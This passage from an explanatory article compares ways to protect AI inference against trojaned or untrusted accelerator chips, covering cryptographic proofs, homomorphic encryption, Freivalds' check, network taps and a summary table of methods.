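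A proof works well against a rare trigger, provided the service proves every token. By default, FlashProve proves only one token per request. A looser option covers every token, but a trojan might be able to make a change that this option still accepts. Solberg estimates that a false Sable proof would have about a one in 10³¹ chance of passing, under idealised assumptions about the hash function.

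The chip that makes the proof can be untrusted, so it doesn't matter who else uses its foundry or design blocks. Only the computer that checks the proof has to work correctly, and a customer can repeat the check on several unrelated machines.

These systems don't hide the weights or the prompt from the accelerator. FlashProve's "zero-knowledge" proofs hide the weights from the person checking the answer, although Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights.

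### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a chip calculate with encrypted data. RSA, an older cipher, shows the principle. With a small example key, anyone can encrypt a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. A chip multiplies 8 by 31 and gets a remainder of 17, which is also the encryption of 8, so it has multiplied 2 by 4 without decrypting either number. This simple form of RSA is insecure and supports only multiplication, but modern schemes can also add.

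A trusted device encrypts the prompt and decrypts the answer. If the owner also encrypts the weights, the accelerator never has the prompt or the weights in readable form. It could still return a wrong result, because this kind of encryption alone doesn't check the calculation.

Merbaum and colleagues say that fully homomorphic encryption can take orders of magnitude more computing resources than the original computation, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) also describes the overhead as significant. Recent measurements on models as large as those used with FlashProve and Sable are hard to find. In 2018 Tramèr and Boneh said that Gazelle, which combined homomorphic encryption with another cryptographic method, ran at no more than a thousandth of their enclave's speed.

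Encryption hides the prompt from a trojan triggered by certain words, but a counter could still trigger the trojan. Two accelerators from the same foundry couldn't decrypt the data by cooperating, because neither has the key. The attacker would need a trojan in the device that holds the key.

### Checks on the chip and off it

Most of these schemes need other hardware to check the accelerator. The idea of using a slower, trusted chip to check a faster, untrusted one predates Slalom. Tramèr and Boneh took it from work by Wahby and colleagues on "verifiable ASICs", which used general-purpose proofs. Wahby and colleagues found that their scheme would break even only if the trusted chip's technology were more than two decades behind the untrusted chip's.

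Freivalds' check needs much less arithmetic than the multiplication it checks, so a trusted factory could plausibly make the checker on an old process. Moving the data to the checker fast enough would be harder. If an accelerator performed 500 trillion multiplications per second, it would finish a 4,096 × 4,096 product about every 0.14 milliseconds. With two-byte numbers, the two input matrices and their product take up 100 megabytes, so the checker would have to read more than 700 gigabytes per second. Preparing the weights in advance, as Slalom does, would reduce that rate by a third.

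Baker and colleagues' study of verifying AI agreements compares checks on the chip with checks off it. Security features inside a chip could give the clearest view of what it is doing, and some are already common. But they are only as trustworthy as the chip's suppliers, and owners might have to replace chips that turned out to be insecure.

Separate devices could work with existing chips, and designers could build them primarily for security. Baker and colleagues consider network taps, which would copy the data passing between accelerators, and sensors for signals such as power use. A small, physically secured cluster could then repeat part of the work and check it against the operator's claims. But a tap copies only data that leaves the chip through the network, so it would miss a trojan that copied weights internally and sent them out by another route. Many of these devices don't exist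 yet, and the most secure network taps would require new hardware around the accelerator.

A cluster that repeats the work also needs its own accelerators. If they come from the same foundry as the chips being inspected, both sets could share a trojan, which physical security won't remove. A simple checker for matrix products avoids this problem because it doesn't need a modern accelerator.

| Method | Protects correctness | Hides inputs from the accelerator | Hides weights from the accelerator |
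|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' check | Yes, for matrix products | No | No |
| Input masking alone | No | Yes | No |
| Slalom, or Maverick with masking | Yes | Yes | No |
| MOSAIC | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weights split between two chips | No | Only with masking | Yes, unless the chips pool their shares |
| Recomputation on another supplier's chip | Yes, unless both chips make the same error | No | No |
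| Random spot checks | Only for the sampled work | No | No |
| Cryptographic proofs | Yes, for the tokens the proof covers | No | No |
| Homomorphic encryption alone | No | Yes | Yes, if the owner encrypts them |
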